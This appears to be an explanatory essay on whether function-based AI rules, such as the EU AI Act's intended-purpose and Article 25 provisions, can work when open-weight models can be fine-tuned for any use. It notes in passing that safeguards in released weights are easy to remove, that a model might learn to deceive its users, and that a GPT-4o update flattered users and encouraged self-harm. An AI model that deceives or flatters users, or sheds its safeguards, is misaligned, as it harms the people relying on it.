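# Can AI be restricted by intended function when open-weight models can be adapted to any use?

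## What it means to restrict AI by function, and what open weights change

Restricting AI by function means imposing a legal duty or ban based on what an AI system is for. A legislature might require anyone who sells software for ranking job applicants to test it for bias, or make it a crime to build a tool that produces sexual images of real people, without regulating other AI. Product law has long worked this way. In the EU, a thermometer sold for taking a child's temperature counts as a medical device, while one sold for cooking does not, even if both contain the same sensor.

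Restricting a product by its intended function requires a recognisable purpose and somebody who can be held responsible for it. Open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, run and change, put both in doubt. The most capable of them can do many unrelated tasks, and the developer cannot recall copies once they are in circulation.

### Weights, fine-tuning and general-purpose models

The model behind a chatbot is, in practice, a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. Developers train the model by running it on enormous quantities of text or images and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. Training a leading model takes a great deal of computing power, but running the finished model takes far less, so anyone with the file and suitable hardware has, for most purposes,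 the model. Some open-weight models need specialised machines, while others fit on a personal device (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*).

Someone who holds a model's weights can also train it further. Fine-tuning is a second, much smaller round of training, on a modest set of examples, that changes what a finished model does. A hospital might fine-tune a model on discharge letters so that it drafts them in the house style, while somebody else might fine-tune the same model so that it stops refusing dangerous requests. The result is a new file, which its maker can keep or pass on. People can also give a model a new job without changing its weights. A programmer can surround it with software that supplies tools and instructions, which developers call scaffolding. Sometimes a paragraph of plain English is enough, as when a user asks a capable chatbot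 to score CVs against a job description.

That last example works because the model is general-purpose, meaning it can do many distinct tasks and developers can build it into many products. A spam filter, by contrast, does only one task. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, prefer the term "foundation model" for much the same thing, a model trained on broad data that others can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

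"Open-weight" is a narrower label than "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, asks for an account of a model's training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account the Initiative asks for. People who download one of these models can change how it behaves but have little means of checking what it learned from.

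### Rules about functions and rules about models

A function-level rule applies to an AI system based on what it is made for, adapted for or used for. For example, the UK's Crime and Policing Bill proposed a new offence in 2025, mentioned by Williams and colleagues, covering AI models that someone has optimised to create child sexual abuse material. The offence could cover one image model but not another of the same size and capability, depending on what someone adapted each one to do.

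A model-level rule applies because of a property of the model itself, such as the amount of computing used to train it or its dangerous capabilities, regardless of how anyone uses it. The EU's AI Act contains rules of this kind for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. Their developers must, among other things, evaluate the models and protect them with adequate cybersecurity. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

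The European Commission's original draft of the AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems only by their intended purpose. It defined this as the use the provider has in mind, as shown by the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Systems for recruitment, marking exams or judging creditworthiness counted as high-risk and carried a long list of duties, while systems for most other purposes carried few or none. This suited the AI products of the time, most of which did one job.

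General-purpose models were already in use by then, but the success of OpenAI's ChatGPT, from November 2022, made the mismatch hard to ignore. The provider of a model that drafts letters, debugs code and will rank job applicants if asked could truthfully say that it has no particular intended purpose. Legislators kept the Act's purpose-based rules and supplemented them with a separate chapter of duties for general-purpose models. Intended purpose still largely determines which AI products carry heavy duties in Europe.

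### Hosted models and open weights

A model with no fixed purpose is easier to govern when somebody controls users' access to it. The developer of a hosted model, also called a closed or closed-weight model, has that control. The model runs on servers the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet without receiving the weights. If a court orders the developer to stop the model from making sexual images of real people, the developer can add a filter that applies to every customer at once, including those who don't want it.

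*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the control that developers of closed models have. They can detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as weaknesses are found, decide who gets access, and withdraw a model. With an open-weight release, "these options are lost permanently". A developer can still publish a filter alongside the weights, but anyone running the model can leave it off, and the safeguards inside the weights are often easy to remove too.

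In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the hosted models behind ChatGPT, and restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year the company released the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two cases, noting that users were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from a single site and that OpenAI could not roll back that release. If a similar flaw had turned up, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and urged people to switch, but the old copies would have kept working as before.

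The developer's lack of control is also why many people choose open weights. A firm can run the model on its own machines without sending its data to anyone, and can rely on it staying the same from year to year. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, from a model small enough to run on the handset. Because the model runs on the user's own device, no developer could monitor that use or switch it off, and the same is true of a model on the laptop of someone making abuse images.

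A developer's control can differ between copies of the same model. A company that publishes a model's weights may also sell access to the model as a service, and it keeps all the usual controls over customers of that service. It also has full control before it releases the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai, a Chinese developer, judged its GLM-5.3 model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that in August 2026 it held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards. Once the weights are released, the developer can no longer control how people use the copies they download.

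### From a released model to a finished product

Half a dozen parties may stand between the published weights and the person a system affects, and much of the argument over function-level rules is about which of them the law can reach.

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, is the developer of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a "3T-class" model, which is to say one with roughly three trillion weights, far too many for a home computer. On 23 October 2026 the model became available through Moonshot's own paid service only, with a promise that the weights would follow by 4 November, as Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded that day. Moonshot kept the promise. It put the weights on Hugging Face, as reported in TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Hugging Face is an American company whose site stores models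 and lets others download them, and that makes it the host. (A host in this sense is not the same as the developer of a hosted model. It hands out copies and does not see what people do with them afterwards.)

The rest of the chain is invented but ordinary. A small software firm in Lyon, the modifier, downloads the weights, rents data-centre machines to run them on, and fine-tunes the model on several years of hiring decisions. A vendor of personnel software licenses the result and builds it into a tool for shortlisting applicants. Because the vendor sells the tool under its own name, it is the provider under the EU's AI Act. A supermarket chain buys the tool and uses it under its own authority, which makes it the deployer. The recruiter who operates the tool is the user. The applicants have no role in the chain, although the rule about hiring software exists to protect them.

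Nothing Moonshot did in this example related to hiring. The model acquired its hiring function in Lyon, through the choice of training data, and that function became an intended purpose in the legal sense when the vendor wrote its sales material. The chain is shorter when someone downloads a smaller model, fine-tunes it at home to undress classmates in photographs, and uses it alone. The modifier and the user are then the same person, and there is no provider, no sale and no document that declares a purpose.

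Williams and colleagues call the developer of the original model "upstream" and those who modify it "downstream". The downstream group ranges from individuals to large corporations around the world, and they expect it to grow. Downstream modifiers are useful because the companies that build general models mostly lack the staff and specialist knowledge to adapt them for fields such as healthcare. But a modifier may know too little about the underlying model to judge what a change has done to it, and the original developer is unlikely to foresee every change. Casper and colleagues add that the chains behind open models often involve many rounds of modification and several legal jurisdictions, which makes it harder to establish who is accountable when the final model causes harm. Even the short chain in the Lyon example involves Chinese, American and French companies.

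### How capable open-weight models now are

This matters because the best open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lag by taking an open model's score on a broad index of ability and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows by a day every day until the next open release, so it depends on when it is measured. Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a different index and estimated in May that the lag had averaged four months since January.

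Hacking ability has been studied more closely because governments worry about it. In its July post, AISI compared two open models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with a series of closed ones. On 70 short problems in skills such as finding vulnerabilities and breaking cryptography, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months before. In the main simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model from nearly seven months before. AISI therefore estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from the six to ten it measured through most of 2025. It regards the network result as the weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and it thinks its set-up slightly understated what the open models could do.

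AISI also warned that the estimate did not show whether open models would match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April. A partial answer came within weeks, when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) puts it clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 and well behind the leading models. On the same simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest models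 did so for about 20 of the flaws.

The most recent estimate of the cyber gap is for GLM-5.3, the model whose weights Z.ai had briefly held back. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry places it level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. That lag is at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch measures the gap differently, so the figure isn't enough to conclude that the gap has begun to widen, but it also shows no sign of the gap closing further.

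A gap in months also doesn't measure what the trailing model can do, and GLM-5.3 can do a good deal. When a software maker publishes a security fix, the fix reveals the flaw before every user has installed it. Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 such fixes for Firefox in an offline test environment. Working without human help, it broke into six recent versions for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. It built web pages that could read files from a visitor's computer and send them to an attacker. The researchers could not get the same result with Chrome, though they think better prompting or a stronger model might succeed.

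## The argument that function rules fail, and the reply that they bind lawful users

Some people argue that function-level rules cannot work for open-weight models. Anyone can download a highly capable model, and a law restricting the ranking of job applicants does not change its weights. Others reply that the law doesn't need to change them. In the hiring example, a legislature can still fine the software firm in Lyon, the vendor and the supermarket.

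### The adaptability argument

The case against function-level rules has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A general-purpose model can serve any function, including those the law restricts.
2. Redirecting the model to a new function is fast and cheap.
3. Publishing the weights ends the developer's control over how people use them.
4. Therefore a rule about the model's intended function does not limit what the model ends up doing.

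All three premises are empirical, so evidence could refute them.

"Any function" is too strong, since Kimi K3 never got its own code running in the British and American governments' Chrome test. But the argument requires only that a model can perform whichever function a given rule restricts. To refute that, someone would have to find a restricted function that competent people with a realistic budget cannot get open models to perform. Some weapons-related tasks might qualify, if a developer had kept the relevant knowledge out of the training data. Ranking job applicants clearly does not. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) note in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that a general model's test scores are often a poor guide to how well it does a specific job, but an employer can reject applicants on the basis of a bad ranking as easily as a good one.

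The cost of adapting a model depends on the new function. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) recounts that in March 2023 researchers at Stanford University spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA, a language model from Meta, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Teaching a model to design a pathogen is a very different task from teaching it to hold a conversation, and may cost a very different amount. The premise that open-weight models can be adapted to any use would be false for a particular function if adapting the model took so much data, computing power and skill that few people could manage it. Experimenters can measure this by trying to adapt an open-weight model to that function.

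The argument's hardest premise to dispute is that publishing the weights ends the developer's control. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence to give any foreign person access to two of its hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how Anthropic switched the models off for all customers worldwide because it couldn't check every user's nationality. No developer could do that with weights it had published. To refute the premise, someone would have to invent a way to disable copies remotely that their holders could not remove.

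However, companies other than the developer can also exercise control. Many users of the largest open models will pay a company to run them, and that company can turn customers away. If most use of open models goes through such companies, the premise is still true but matters much less.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow, because the premises are about what people could do with a model and the conclusion is about what they will do. Most drivers slow down outside a school even though their cars can break the speed limit. The argument needs a further premise, that people who want a restricted function will pursue it whatever the law says, and this is true of only some people. If a new rule made restricted uses rarer while open models stayed as adaptable as before, that would refute the conclusion.

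The argument's strength also depends on whose intention the rule refers to. If the law depended only on the purpose that Moonshot AI declared for Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot could write in its documentation that the model is not for recruitment, and the firm in Lyon could then build a recruitment tool from it without breaking any rule. The adaptability argument succeeds against a law like that, but it is much weaker against one that imposes duties on whoever gives the model its new purpose, because redirecting the model triggers those duties. If redirecting is easy, the authorities have more people to supervise, but the law still binds those people.

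### The lawful-actor reply

The case for function-level rules also has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Laws bind people and organisations, not weights.
2. Much of the harm comes from identifiable firms that obey the law or that authorities can punish.
3. Authorities can reach many of those who make, sell and host harmful tools, even when they cannot reach some of the users.
4. Therefore function-level rules can reduce harm even though the model stays as adaptable as before.

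The reply depends on empirical claims about who causes the harm and whom the authorities can reach, and these are truer of some harms than others. A supermarket chain that screens applicants with illegal software has a registered address, a bank account and personnel staff who could testify, and rejected applicants can sue it. None of that applies to someone who fine-tunes a model at home under a false name. The reply would therefore fail for a harm that came mainly from anonymous individuals, or from people in countries that won't cooperate. It would also fail if firms ignored the rule because nobody checked.

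Rules for makers, sellers and hosts matter most when users can do little on their own. A teenager who doesn't know how to fine-tune a model needs an app that somebody else built, and the authorities can act against the builder. The rules matter less for a skilled programmer who already has the weights on a laptop and may not need anyone else's help.

Holding a reachable firm responsible can still be slow and expensive. Wang and colleagues explain that the law generally holds people liable only for harm they could have foreseen, and the developer of a general model can foresee few of its uses. Courts don't hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people organise by phone. American product law also usually spares the supplier of a sound component when another company builds it into a dangerous product. A court can apply that rule only if it can tell the component from the product, but fine-tuning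 alters the component itself. In the Lyon example, a court might have to work out which of the tool's faults came from Moonshot's training and which from the hiring data, which would make the case longer and costlier. The law can avoid some of this by making everyone in the supply chain liable to the victim and leaving them to divide the damages among themselves, as product liability already does.

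Function-level rules can also burden many people who are doing nothing wrong. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from companies using AI for decisions that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or health care. They argue that, read literally, the bill could have covered an employer who merely advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. An employer secretly using an open model to discriminate would presumably not have complied. The example is a good argument against defining a function that broadly, but a weaker one against rules for software that ranks applicants.

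Their other objection is harder to answer by drafting the rules better. A model might learn during training to deceive its users, and a supermarket recruiter would not be able to tell. Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the largest developers as organisations, for example those spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They accept that legislators may still need some rules about use.

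### A shared premise and opposite conclusions

In July 2023, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, published *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, one of the best-known defences of regulating use. Howard (2023) was replying to a paper that Anderljung and colleagues had published that month, and on which he had given feedback. He and they agree on much about the technology, including that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm.

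Anderljung and colleagues argue that a developer can't tell in advance whether a model's ability to write persuasive copy will serve a company's newsletter or a propaganda campaign. They add that nobody can test a model on every task it might perform, that users keep discovering abilities the developer missed, and that some users find ways around the safeguards. Howard argues that a general-purpose model is like a computer, and that nobody can build a computer that is incapable of sending a blackmail threat.

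Anderljung and colleagues conclude from this that governments should act before a dangerous model spreads. They propose safety standards for the developers of the most capable models, perhaps backed by licences, and suggest holding back the open release of potentially dangerous capabilities until developers can show that safe deployment is feasible. They consider rules for particular sectors valuable but insufficient, because they worry most about criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, who are much harder to regulate than the companies such rules bind in fields like energy or policing.

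Howard draws the opposite conclusion, arguing that if nobody can make the model itself safe, the law can only try to make its uses safe. He reasons that a model is a mathematical function that does nothing until someone connects it to something, so the law should regulate high-risk applications and punish people who cause harm. He supported the rules for high-risk applications in the draft EU AI Act. In his view, restricting the models themselves would leave a few companies with full access to a very powerful technology while everyone else got a narrow, supervised version. He argues that rivals and criminals would then steal the weights or pay to train their own models, at a cost he put at about $100 million at the time.

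To stop people who mean to do harm, Howard relies more on other users than on the law. He expects most people with access to powerful models to use them to create and protect, and he expects experts with full access to find threats and counter them. His case for open release therefore depends on a prediction that openness will help defenders more than attackers. The premise he shares with Anderljung and colleagues can't settle whether that prediction is true, and the answer could differ between hacking, where defenders can patch software, and biological weapons, where they would have to protect human bodies.

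Howard's claim that determined people will get the weights anyway also closely resembles the adaptability argument. It shows that some people will evade controls on release, but imperfect controls can still reduce harm, for the same reason that imperfect function-level rules can. Release controls may delay a dangerous capability or keep it from less skilled people. A critic can't consistently reject one kind of rule for being imperfect and defend the other because it works on most people.

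The same split appears over whether anyone can list a general model's uses. Jeremie Harris told a Canadian parliamentary committee that nobody can, according to testimony published by openparliament.ca. He concluded that regulating use by use would be a "losing game of whac-a-mole", at least for the most extreme risks. Wang and colleagues also start from the enormous variety of uses but conclude that the model is the wrong thing to regulate. They argue that a children's story and a loan decision raise different concerns, so a rule covering the model behind both can refer only to technical features such as its size or training compute, which are poor indicators of either harm. They would regulate the loan decision directly. The two positions are compatible, since Harris is talking about extreme risks and Wang and colleagues make an exception for catastrophic ones.

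The variety of possible uses also makes it hard to test a model before release. An article in Fortune (2026) points out that nobody can predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist when a regulator certified the system. The article recommends continuous evaluation in real use and compares AI with human activities such as driving and medicine, which the law regulates because of their consequences.

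### Who argues for regulating use

The idea of regulating use has supporters with different motives. The engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum published a version in early 2026, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*. Writing for the venture capital firm a16z, Perault (2025) had made the case a year earlier in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*. The firm benefits when technology start-ups do well, so it has a commercial interest in light rules on AI development.

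Perault argues partly from history. US lawmakers did not regulate the technical protocols beneath the web and email, but they held people responsible for what they did online. Similarly, if someone attacks a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not dictate how to make hammers. Existing laws on fraud, civil rights and unfair trade practices already apply when the offender uses AI. Perault concedes that prosecutors may need technical training and agencies may need more resources to enforce these laws. He adds that start-ups, unlike large companies, cannot put dozens of lawyers on a complicated law about model development.

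The worry about start-ups is reasonable, but the historical argument leaves out the many technologies that governments regulate before anyone misuses them. Car makers must meet safety standards however carefully their customers drive, and nuclear law restricts access to nuclear material. A hammer is also a poor comparison for a model that millions of people can copy. One hammer can do only limited damage, so lawmakers can wait until someone commits a crime with it.

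The commercial interest doesn't discredit the view, which also has non-commercial supporters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues in *Smart AI Policy Means Examing Its Real Harms and Benefits* that language models are general-purpose technologies and that regulators should look at how a particular organisation's use of them affects people. An earlier Tech Policy Press article on the EU's plans argued that good model design cannot settle whether a particular application should exist at all. However well built an essay-grading model is, only a rule about the function can address whether a school should let software grade essays.

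### Two invented examples

Some simple arithmetic shows why both sides can sound right. All the numbers in this part are invented.

Take biased hiring software first. Suppose lawful firms cause 95% of the harm, and a new rule stops 60% of their share. The other 5% comes from people who mostly ignore the law, and the rule deters only 10% of that. The total harm falls by

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.575, or 57.5%.

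The adaptability argument correctly predicts that some people will evade the rule, but for this harm their evasion makes very little difference. Stopping everyone who ignores the law would reduce the harm by only another 4.5 percentage points, whereas raising the share that the rule stops among lawful firms from 60% to 70% would reduce it by another 9.5 points.

The result depends heavily on who causes the harm. If lawful firms cause 5% of it and people who ignore the law cause 95%, the same rule, with its effect on each group unchanged, reduces total harm by only 12.5%.

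Suppose that 50 people want to use an open-weight model to cause a catastrophe, such as the release of an engineered pathogen. Each has a 1% chance of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance that all 50 fail is 0.99^50, or 60.5%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 39.5%. If the law deters half of them, that chance falls to 22.2%.

That is a cut of about 44%, which isn't dramatically worse than the 57.5% in the hiring example, but the remaining harm is far worse. Some people still lose jobs unfairly under the hiring rule, and the authorities can keep improving enforcement, whereas the other rule still leaves a more than one-in-five chance of a catastrophe. To get that chance below 5%, the law would have to stop 45 of the 50 people who were already prepared to commit mass murder.

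Whether a function-level rule is good enough therefore depends on who causes the harm and whether society can tolerate a single failure. A rule that most people follow succeeds when harm accumulates from many separate acts, but it may be far from enough when one person can cause a disaster.

The second result also depends on how many people are able to try, and publishing the weights may increase that number. With 500 people instead of 50, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 99.3%, and deterring half would still leave it at 91.9%. This possible increase is the main reason to consider acting before release. If something cut each person's chance of success from 1% to 0.1%, the risk from the original 50 would drop to 4.9%, about the same as stopping 45 of them.

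Lawful firms could help bring about that last change. Someone making a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and expertise as well as a model. Wang and colleagues describe measures such as screening orders for biological materials and licensing researchers who handle the most dangerous agents, and Howard suggests protecting sensitive places such as chemical laboratories. A supplier who refuses a suspicious order can stop an attacker who isn't deterred by the threat of prison. But this works only while attackers can't avoid the supplier. Wang and colleagues warn that AI might find ways to make weapons from materials that nobody controls, and a cyberattack may not need physical supplies.

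### Blocking a release in rare cases

Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, tries to allow for both situations. Dries Buytaert founded Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, and says he firmly supports open weights. He wrote in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering measures against Chinese open-weight models. More than 230 companies and organisations had just signed a letter defending open weights. The heads of Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive had already responded too. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) denied ever having advocated a ban, called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and supported mandatory safety testing before release for both open and closed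 models. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it too has a commercial interest in the outcome.

Buytaert would give each party duties that match what it controls. Developers would be responsible for testing and for the decision to release, and hosts for showing where a model came from and checking the files. Companies that build products would be responsible for what the model can access and which actions need a person's approval, and users for deliberate misuse. He once thought software needed something like the US Food and Drug Administration, but changed his mind because the agency approves a drug for one or more intended uses, and a general-purpose model has too many. He now prefers the way governments regulate driving, with separate rules for car makers, drivers and the bars that serve drivers alcohol.

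He makes an exception for models that could cause mass casualties or comparable damage. He argues that the release of such a model may be the last moment at which anyone has meaningful control. He would require clear evidence before blocking it, showing that the release would make catastrophe much easier than existing models and tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The second condition would fail if people could get a similar model from another country. He had seen no public evidence by July 2026 that an open-weight model had crossed the threshold, but he thought one eventually would.

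The test has a weakness when models improve in small steps. Each new release may add only a little to what people can already download, so no single release makes catastrophe "much easier", even if ten together do. A government using the test would need to compare a new model's risk with a fixed level as well as with the risk from existing models.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar position on legal grounds. They would normally regulate uses, and would regulate the technology itself only as a last resort, when three conditions hold: rules about conduct are impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the benefits of the restriction outweigh its drawbacks. Their clearest case for regulating the technology is catastrophic misuse, because punishing someone afterwards would come too late.

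They also include sexual images of real people made without their consent, a harm that falls between the two invented examples. Individuals can make these images cheaply and in large numbers, and each one can do lasting damage to the person it shows, but no single image is a catastrophe for society. Wang and colleagues suggest that the law might require image generators to include filters that block such images, but admit that people have often evaded the filters tried so far. When people run an open-weight image model without its filter, a function-level rule has to work mainly through those who build, sell and host the tools, and through the threat of punishment for making or sharing the images.

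## Laws that attach duties to a declared purpose

Hiring software is a favourable case for function-level rules because the authorities can reach most of the organisations that use it. The EU's AI Act has detailed rules for such software, and nearly all of them depend on its intended purpose. What the provider has said or written about the system determines that purpose, which under Article 3(12) includes the context and conditions of use.

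### How a purpose makes a system high-risk

A system can become high-risk through existing product-safety law if it is a product such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an independent body to assess that product. It can also become high-risk if its purpose appears in Annex III to the Act, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Uses not on the list don't count, although the Commission can add to it. The employment entry in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those used to target job advertisements, filter applications and evaluate candidates.

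The provider of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document how it works, make human oversight possible, and show that the system is accurate and robust. The system must also pass a conformity assessment, a formal check against these requirements, before it goes on sale.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that adding a human reviewer does not make a listed use low-risk, because the reviewer doesn't change what the system is for. The provider can, however, claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, improves work a person has already finished, or looks for patterns in past decisions. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Providers judge for themselves whether a system qualifies, but they must document their reasoning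 and register the system, and the authorities can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

In its examples for employment, the European Commission treats a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk even if recruiters can override the ranking. A tool that extracts information from CVs and files it in a searchable database is exempt, and so is one that schedules interviews. A user could do all three with the same open-weight model by changing the prompt. "Put each applicant's work history in a table" would probably be exempt, and "list the five best applicants" would probably be high-risk. An inspector could not tell from the weights which rules applied, and would have to look at the product's instructions, advertising and output.

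The same examples include a system that chooses which social media users see a job advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan criticised the Texas bill because it might cover such systems, and the European list covers them deliberately. But the heaviest duties fall on the provider of the targeting system, not on every employer that places an advertisement.

### Who takes on the duties when the purpose changes

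The adaptability argument succeeds against a law that considers only the purpose the original developer declared, but Article 25 of the Act also covers later changes of purpose. Under the current wording, published online in the European Commission's *Article 25*, anyone who changes the intended purpose of an existing system so that it becomes high-risk counts as the provider of a high-risk system and has all of a provider's duties. This includes changes to general-purpose systems. The same duties apply to anyone who puts their own name on an existing high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

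*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper from the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of a company that licenses an ordinary chat system and builds a recruiting tool on top of it. The tool sends the system a job description and a batch of CVs in a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has not retrained anything, but it has become the provider of a high-risk system, because a change of purpose is enough under Article 25, even without a technical change.

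Article 25 refers to changing the purpose of a "system", whereas someone who downloads weights gets only a model. This difference matters little in practice. For example, the vendor in the Lyon case sells its shortlisting tool under its own name, so it has the same duties under the Act's general definition of a provider, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*. The Lyon software firm supplies a component, so it must agree in writing with the vendor what information, technical access and help it will give.

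Article 25 waives the written agreement for people who publish tools and components, other than general-purpose models, under a free and open-source licence. On a literal reading, Moonshot would therefore need an agreement with a vendor it has never heard of, which got the model from a firm that downloaded it anonymously. Perhaps the licence that accompanies the weights could serve as the agreement, but this is unclear from the article.

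Article 25 also requires the provider of the original system to help whoever turns it into a high-risk one by handing over technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and ways the system fails, and giving access for testing. A provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. This exemption gives providers a reason to forbid high-risk uses whether or not they expect anyone to obey. A customer that ignores the prohibition then has a full set of duties and less information to meet them with. CERRE notes that it is unclear what form the prohibition must take, whether technical measures must back it up, and whether it also cancels the separate duty to make a written agreement.

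The Act doesn't appear to require the new provider to tell the old one about the change. CERRE doubts that a company selling access to a hosted system could monitor all its customers' uses, and a developer that publishes weights can monitor almost none. To enforce Article 25 against people who adapt open models, authorities will therefore have to find the finished product, perhaps through the EU's register of high-risk systems or a complaint from a rejected applicant.

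### The open-source exemption

Article 2(12) exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but the exemption depends on the system's function. In the wording reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, it does not cover systems that someone places on the market or puts into service as high-risk systems. It also does not cover systems that fall under Article 5, which bans certain practices, or Article 50, which requires transparency about chatbots and AI-generated content. A provider that gave away a CV-ranking tool under an open licence would therefore still be subject to the hiring rules.

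A different exemption covers general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of an open-source model does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities, write documentation for companies building on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, it must publish the weights and details of the model's architecture, and the licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model without paying. Models with systemic risk get no exemption. Oddly, the vendor in the Lyon example could receive less documentation with an open model than with a closed one.

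Article 2(10) of the EU AI Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities from the duties of deployers. The Act's hiring rules were never meant to cover someone experimenting at home, so this exemption is not evidence against those rules.

### Duties that have not started

Nobody can test how well the high-risk rules work, because they do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law published that July, postponed them. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Annex III list, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026).

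A shortage of technical standards was one reason for the delay. Standards turn a phrase such as "appropriate accuracy" into something an engineer can check, and a provider that follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards, on quality management, according to an update that month to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

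The postponement will have effects after 2027 because the Act largely exempts systems that are already on the market when the duties start. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements unless the design changes significantly. (Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.) Open weights may make this exemption easier to exploit. A vendor with its own copy of the weights can leave its product unchanged for years, while a vendor that relies on a hosted model may have to redesign its product when the developer withdraws the old version.

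### The one-third test for modified models

The Act places separate duties on providers of general-purpose models. Unlike the rules for hiring tools, these duties depend on the model itself. In guidelines from July 2025, the Commission said it would generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Models released before the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

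Those guidelines also say when someone who modifies another party's model becomes a model provider, which happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The Commission set this threshold because it did not want every hobbyist who fine-tunes a model to become a provider.

Some arithmetic shows how high that threshold is. A common estimate of training compute is

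compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where a token is a word or part of a word. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Take an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Training it took about

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

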